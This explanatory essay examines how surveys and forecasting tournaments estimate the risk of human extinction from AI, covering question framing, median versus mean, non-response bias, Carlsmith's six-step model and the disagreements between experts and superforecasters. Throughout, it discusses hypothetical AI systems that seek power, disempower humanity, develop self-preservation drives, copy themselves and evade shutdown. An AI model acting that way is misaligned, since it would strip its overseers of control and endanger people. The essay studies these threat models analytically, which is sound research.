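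Adding a deadline lowered the mean estimate slightly, as it should, from 16.2% on the general question to 14.4% on the hundred-year question. A commenter in *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a LessWrong discussion, called it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. The respondents seem to agree with him, since the hundred-year mean is almost nine tenths of the general one.

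The long-run value question is odd in the opposite direction, because its mean is the lowest in the table when it should be the highest. "Extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or severe disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume that the machines would exist. The low mean would make sense if people expected much of the danger to come from weaker AI, but the format probably explains most of it. Someone who divides 100% among five outcomes has to leave room for the good ones, while a question about extinction alone offers no other outcomes to weigh.

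The choice of question can reverse an apparent trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean answer to the general question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could have cited the same survey to report either that researchers' fear had dropped by a third or that it had hardly changed.

### When the same people are asked about dates

Wording matters even more for dates. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047. The 50% date for machines being able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply was 2116. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and her colleagues don't know what explains the gap of almost 70 years. They suggest that thinking through particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver, might make people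 more cautious. They also suggest that some people may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

The team also asks for dates in two formats. Half of the respondents see a list of probabilities and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The others see a list of years and give a probability for each. For machines that beat humans at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. This matters for extinction estimates because the first factor in most of them is the chance of superintelligence by some deadline. Two researchers with the same fears may give quite different ten-year risks because one was thinking in dates and the other in probabilities.

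A separate survey in 2019 had the same problem. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the forecast for high-level machine intelligence among 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 seemed to move later, from 2062 to 2076. But when the team analyzed the two question formats separately, only the people who gave probabilities for fixed years showed a shift that chance would not easily explain.

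### Median and mean

In every row of the table the mean is higher than the median, and in two rows it is about three times as high. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5%, the answer of the person in the middle. The mean is 17.2%, and 12 of those percentage points come from the person who said 60%. If that person had said 30%, the mean would drop to 11.2% and the median would still be 5%.

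Real answers are spread out in much the same way. Most people give low numbers, a substantial minority give high ones, and nobody can answer below zero to balance them. According to Hanania's figures for a December 2024 survey, evidently AI Impacts' latest, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, with some answering 100%.

The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks. There is a stronger case for the mean when someone has to make a decision and has no reason to trust one respondent over another, because the mean gives more weight to the possibility that the pessimists are right. But a few people who answer carelessly or want to make a point can shift the mean more than the median. A newspaper that writes "the average AI researcher thinks there is a 16% chance" wrongly presents the mean as the typical researcher's view, since more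 than half of the researchers gave a much lower number.

### The 2024 survey

Grace's team collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, says the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The team analyzed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

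On the general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the team pooled the answers to all three extinction questions, from 1,489 people, the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of these people gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the same median and, after rounding, the same mean.

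The median answer to the general question doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two points. The median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 and 50, so the median stays at one of these until enough answers shift, then jumps to another. If 51 out of 100 researchers say 5% or less and 49 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two people change their answers from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.1 points. The 2024 respondents were probably somewhat more worried than those in 2023, but their answers don't show that researchers became twice as worried.

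Earlier survey results also varied. In 2016 the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). But the 2019 survey, by a different team, found a median of 2% and a mean of 7% for the same kind of outcome. About 11% of its respondents were certain that AI's effect on humanity would be good or extremely good.

The 2024 figures may not reflect the field's view today. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they predate the break-ins of summer 2026. The team also warns, according to Portfolio, that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where the team finds people to survey. People like Hubinger and Coxon, whose warnings made the subject front-page news, may therefore be hard for this kind of survey to reach.

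### A change of nearly six orders of magnitude

The most extreme framing effect in this area comes from a 2023 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI, using different versions of the question. One group first read the odds of some unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that this group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the answers to the other version.

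A drop of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, turns 5% into one in 20 million. These two estimates would lead to very different policies, even though nothing about AI had changed between them.

AI Impacts' respondents may also say 5% when they mean something tiny. A box that asks for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, so someone who considers extinction very unlikely but not impossible may just pick a small one. Grace gives several replies in the FAQ. Rounding to a whole number doesn't explain an answer of 5%, because someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would write 0 or 1. It also seems unlikely that the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant something minute. To her knowledge, nobody has replicated the effect. Finally, respondents who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines give numbers similar to or somewhat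 higher than those of other respondents. She would expect their numbers to be lower if hearing about other unlikely events permanently lowered people's estimates, because people who think about a risk for years come across many such comparisons.

Her point about rounding seems right. The argument from people who have thought a lot about the danger is weaker, because being worried about AI is a reason to think about it, and people who find the danger silly tend to stop early. The lightning example might remind people how small a probability can be, or it might suggest that the researchers want an answer like one in several hundred thousand. The study changed the examples and the answer format together, so we can't tell from its result which mattered more, or which version came closer to what people believed. Many of the college graduates may not have had a settled belief at all. AI researchers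 are more used to numbers and know the subject better, so a similar test on them would probably produce a smaller gap, but even a gap of two orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 0.05%.

### Who doesn't reply

When only 15% of people reply to a survey, their views may differ from those of the people who don't. The resulting error is called *non-response bias*. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to reply.

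In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 results, Paul Christiano estimated how much the answers could depend on who replied. Roughly 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply, the true share would be about 20% by his estimate, or 18% by a more exact calculation. At the overall response rate of 15%, about 33% of the worried researchers and 11% of the others would have replied.

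A much smaller bias could change the 5% median. On the long-run value question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If about 17% of the researchers with that view had replied, and about 13% of the others, then only half of all the researchers would hold it, and any larger difference would push the true median below 5%. But it would take a very large bias to make this a fringe opinion. Even if researchers with that view had been three times as likely to reply as the others, 31% of all the researchers would hold it.

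Grace first defends the 15% response rate as normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A somewhat larger survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did its job at least as well as others do. But the 85% who didn't reply may still think differently from those who did, since surveys with normal response rates may be biased too.

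Grace has better evidence on how people's views about risk could have affected who replied. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people had little reason to expect questions about extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that the median answer would still be 5% even if those who dropped out and the few who skipped the extinction question were the least worried of all. In 2022 she also sent invitations under different names and logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to see whether a link to the AI safety community drew more replies. She noticed no pattern, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

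Women were about two thirds as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up around a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have shifted the results by much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would make the published figures slightly too low.

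Respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as for all respondents. Those who chose "very little" might not remember ever thinking about the subject, and for those who chose "a little" it had come up in a few conversations. This is the strongest reply to the concern that people took the survey to raise the alarm, because few in this group can have done so. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the subject, which limits how many AI safety specialists can have been in the sample.

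Another result also suggests that the respondents were not mainly campaigners, although Grace doesn't use it in her defense. Of the 671 people asked about other people's fears, more than half said that concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

These results make it unlikely that worried activists produced the 5% median, but they also raise doubt about what the number means. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a question and answers 5% has probably made up the number on the spot. The answer shows that they don't dismiss the idea, but it gives little information about whether the risk is 5% or 0.5%. Grace says the forecasts are rough and not very reliable, and that their main use is to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk.

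She also concedes that the survey can't separate extinction from other disasters. Her team grouped extinction with severe disempowerment to include every outcome that would effectively end humanity's prospects. In written comments, some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction. The share of the 5% or 10% that represents extinction is unknown and may well be small.

### Other groups and other questions

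Results from other surveys can look very different, sometimes because they asked different people and sometimes because they asked about a different event.

Estimates depend on who is asked. In a February 2026 poll of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety communities, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. These figures are much higher than those in the AI Impacts surveys for a similar outcome, even though the poll's question had a deadline. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose careers in preventing it, so the poll is a good guide to what this community believes but not to what AI researchers in general believe.

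The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60 and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. Some AI Impacts respondents may well feel the same way, but once they enter a number, it looks the same as a considered estimate.

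Answers also differ when people are asked to name their own worries. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is compatible with the 10% median, because a person can take a small chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

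The most alarming numbers come from a study that counted harms far smaller than extinction as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks, assuming business as usual. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. An expert could therefore expect several such catastrophes by 2030 and still consider extinction almost impossible. A Delphi study is also designed to let experts influence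 one another, so their final answers, like Hinton's 10 to 20%, are estimates adjusted for other people's views.

A more recent survey, which the news site Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026, did not ask for percentages. It questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. But 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, and only 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. These answers can't be compared with a median of 10%, because "plausible" is as vague as Christiano's "meaningful risk" and a "major risk" is not the same as a disaster.

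Almost 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow down the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, says that more than half of respondents to what is apparently the same survey favored slowing or stopping it. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and another 34% chose faster progress. Opinion may have shifted after the events of summer 2026, but the two surveys also used different answer options and different samples. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random, a 40% share would have a margin of error of nearly ten points.

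*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the general AI Impacts question. Each model was asked five times, and the paper compares the averages with the answers of the 1,321 researchers from 2023. Almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. These answers are not equivalent to those of 241 more experts, because the models learned from largely overlapping text, including a great deal of human writing about AI risk and probably many articles about the AI Impacts surveys. Their developers also train them in how to talk about such subjects. A model trained on many reports that researchers put the risk at 5 or 10% may do little more than repeat those estimates when it answers 10%, so its answer may not be an independent check on them.

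## Can an extinction estimate be tested, and why do informed people still disagree?

The surveys record what AI researchers say about the risk, but they can't show whether those estimates are accurate. One way to test an estimate is to wait, although nobody will be left to check it if humanity goes extinct. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will count heavily against anyone who said in 2026 that extinction within ten years was 99% likely. It will hardly count against Hubinger, who thought survival much more likely than extinction. Survival would favor an estimate of 0.01% over his by a factor of only about 1.1.

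Anyone who wants to judge an estimate sooner has to ask how the forecaster arrived at it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic: count how often similar things have happened, deduce the answer from a reliable model, or ask people to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for extinction from AI. They don't mind researchers making such forecasts or companies using them privately, but they don't want governments to restrict anyone's freedom based on a number nobody can justify.

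### Counting past cases

Counting works best when there are many similar cases and someone has kept good records. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against p(doom), gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who went through the parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could repeat his sums, and a large mistake would have shown up in the next year's records.

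The set of past cases behind such a frequency is a *reference class*, and someone has to choose it. A car insurer can use all the drivers in a city, or only those of the same age with the same kind of car. The resulting estimates might differ by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied forecasters for twenty years, gave the example of a Greek exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. All of these have happened before, so the forecaster could at least calculate several frequencies and compare them.

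People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that anyone who gives a probability to a one-off event has to decide what kind of event it is, even if the probability is only a personal degree of belief. Treating extinction from AI as a new technology going wrong suggests a different probability than treating it as the arrival of a new kind of intelligence.

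The longest record available for estimating extinction risk is human survival, which spans roughly 3,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction had been 1% in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in ten trillion, so the risk in an ordinary century is probably far below 1%. Some philosophers object that nobody could have observed any other result. The record also includes no century with machines that could outthink people. People who expect superintelligence to be like other inventions will still find the record reassuring, while those who expect it to be like the arrival of humans on a new continent, which often wiped out the large mammals there, will count those cases instead and get a much higher number. Counting can't settle their disagreement because they have to decide what superintelligence resembles before choosing what to count.

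### Deducing the risk from a model

People can estimate the risk of a disaster that nobody has seen, such as a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency changes with their energy, so they can extrapolate to much larger ones. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Together, these results give the probability of such a disaster. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process.

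Nobody has a model like this for AI. Some researchers predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Their predictions depend on guesses about the brain, and even if they got the date right, we still wouldn't know who would be in control afterwards.

The best-known attempt to reason through the whole path to catastrophe is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. He divided the path into six steps, ending in catastrophe by 2070, and gave each a conditional probability.

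| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People are able to build such systems, at a cost they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but still look attractive enough to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
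| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5%, covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and leaves out misuse.

Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities to steps 3 and 5. On step 3, developers may only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many that don't. He did think it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. On step 5, a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina did, but far short of the defeat of all humanity. He thought people might still respond effectively at that point, though he was far from sure.

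In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had warned from the start that it was unstable. When he used low or high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. The multiplication is deductive, but he had no equivalent of the thousands of observed impacts to help him set the six numbers, so every step rests on judgment.

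Yudkowsky objects that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low an answer, an error he calls the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, and the underestimates compound. Suppose the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, but a cautious forecaster gives each one 80%. The product should be about 74%, but the forecaster gets 26%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, many safeguards have presumably failed, so the next failure is more likely than it seems today. The catastrophe might also happen without one of the steps.

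Carlsmith accepts this last point. He treats his figure as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, and would add a percentage point or two to cover the missing paths. On the other points, he replies that people who use fewer steps, or guess the conclusion directly, can easily forget how many things have to go wrong. He also repeated the calculation with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He then reworded the steps as ways for things to go well, and the answer stayed at about 5%. He admits these are weak checks, since he had grown used to the six-step version. Giving the versions to different people, as AI Impacts does with its questions, would have been more informative.

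Dividing the argument into steps also makes parts of it easier to investigate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to claims about AI systems, such as the claim that some will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test current models for this kind of awareness, though they can't test the 5% estimate.

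### Trusting good forecasters

People trust a weather forecaster without following her reasoning if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she says 70%. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and results *calibration*, and it takes a long series of forecasts to show. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The *Brier score* measures accuracy by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the best forecasters have the lowest average scores.

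*Superforecasters* are people who have done unusually well at forecasting, mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within a year or two. It is unclear whether their skill carries over to extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who has predicted many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections would not be a good reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

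They also argue that a track record can't expose someone who exaggerates tiny risks. Imagine one forecaster who always knows the exact probability of an event, and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The two forecasters answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the Brier score, the better forecaster would need about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the other. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, the number would be about a hundred million.

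The problem is smaller than these numbers suggest. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, so an organizer could save time by asking only about rare events. Even fewer questions would be needed to catch someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events would happen. But the main obstacle is again the missing reference class, because the organizer would need hundreds of rare events similar enough to extinction from AI for skill at forecasting them to carry over.

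The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the study with the lightning example, tried to draw out experts' best judgment in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. Because no one could be paid for correctly predicting extinction after it happened, the organizers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' answers. Bonuses for predicting others' answers reward careful thought only if it helps with those predictions. Now that the results are public, participants in another tournament could earn such bonuses by giving predictions close to the published answers.

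According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers hoped that experts, who knew the subjects, and superforecasters, who knew how to forecast, would reach similar answers by talking to each other, but they mostly didn't. The table combines medians for all causes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, with the AI figures that Narayanan and Kapoor quote.

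| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe from any cause that kills over a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

News reports of the tournament can differ by a factor of eight depending on which group they quote. The Irish Times printed the superforecasters' 0.38%, while IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* wrote that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI "near 3 per cent". The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter answered 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter answered 12% or more.

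Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The tournament was an imperfect test of whether argument can change people's views, though. One reader commented on the institute's announcement that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten most of their own reasoning. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI, so the experts who signed up were probably more worried than their colleagues who didn't.

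### What happened to the short-run forecasts

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across this result and those on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

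Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results as a whole don't support trusting the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%. Neither group beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. People who did well on the short-run questions were about as worried about the long run as people who did badly.

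Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress probably also underestimated the chance that superintelligence arrives early, so they should somewhat raise their estimates of extinction risk over the next few decades. But AI solving olympiad problems sooner than expected is poor evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence, or whether it would kill them if they couldn't.

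The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

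| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures show how much an expert's answer depends on the speed of progress, though they are not estimates of extinction. The estimated risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario, and the estimated risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

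Superforecasters still think AI is likely to cause serious harm. The panel's median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters seem to doubt that such disasters will grow into extinction, and Carlsmith had a similar doubt at step 5.

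Adding more experts to the panel won't remove most of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute can also misdescribe its own questions. Readers of its *Introducing LEAP* noted that it revised one early result after a blogger called titotal showed that it had mishandled a question in which panelists were in effect predicting other people's judgments.

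### What separates the camps

People who think the skeptics simply haven't heard the arguments can cite Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked or had published in AI, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

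The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophic risks. Many respondents held some beliefs from each cluster. In the whole sample, 51% expected such drives to emerge and 43% thought the catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks.

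Field also found that many of these experts didn't know basic AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the thesis that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.) Experts who were more familiar with such terms tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight*, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought humans can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

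Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. This may be true of some people, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Only about 25 people in the sample knew scalable oversight well, and some of them were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a fellowship on AI safety. Safety researchers know the terms because they chose to work on the danger. Field also gave everyone a short text to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article. None of the texts clearly changed anyone's opinion, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

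The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a much longer one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading background material, debating online and holding video calls. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the effective altruism community. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

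Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this more narrowly than most people do, as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the economy stays below $1 trillion a year. Disempowerment alone would not have counted.

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because of the skeptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. After the 2022 tournament, Alexander had suggested that many participants were too new to the arguments to take them in. That can't be the main explanation here, because each side could summarize the other's case well. Field's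 explanation has the same problem, since the skeptics still put the risk at about one in 800 after spending 80 hours on the subject.

The researchers also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds the most. In their example of a strong crux, a concerned participant starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two has to be 25%, because otherwise she should already have changed her estimate.

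One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI systems could copy themselves without help and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be a little less worried if AI progressed for several more years without such a demonstration. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

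Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group wanted to know how alignment research would go. The skeptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies, and whether people would observe AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The break-ins of summer 2026 are roughly the kind of evidence the skeptics asked for, but they may not have changed the skeptics' minds, because humans regained control. Neither group cared much about AI's near-term effect on the economy. Both said they would learn a lot from seeing people on their own side change their minds, probably because they trust those people to do so only for a good reason.

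The two groups agreed about more than their extinction estimates suggest. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's 40%. But they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future at very different times, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

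The two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI overtook people at most mental work. The skeptics expected AI to take longer to become far better than humans at everything, including physical work. They also thought that AI systems were less likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction, that killing every human would be hard even for a very advanced system, and that society would respond better to the danger. Behind these views were different reference classes, and eight weeks of discussion gave neither group a reason to switch. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust arguments with many steps.

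### Acting on a number nobody can check

People usually defend these estimates by saying that governments have to decide something. A government that does nothing until it has a justified number is acting as though the risk were small. Carlsmith similarly says that people's actions often amount to a bet about the future, whether or not they state the odds.

The Cosmos Institute answers that institutions often act without such a number. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, set limits for harms they can observe, and spend more as evidence comes in. This seems sensible, but officials still have to decide how much to spend on AI and how much on pandemics, and their decision will reflect some estimate of the two risks even if nobody writes it down.

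Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a cautious government should also ask whether its policies would be adequate if the risk were high. This reply seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that a government that forces a company to give up a product owes it, in fairness, a better reason than a forecaster's hunch.

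An estimate that nobody can check is a particularly poor trigger for regulation. IDM reports that many risk-management frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years "intolerable", which would normally make countermeasures mandatory. If rewording a question can change people's answers by a factor of two or more, it can also move them across a threshold like that. Officials may also not know how to interpret the number. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she put her p(doom) at 15% and described her view as optimistic, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

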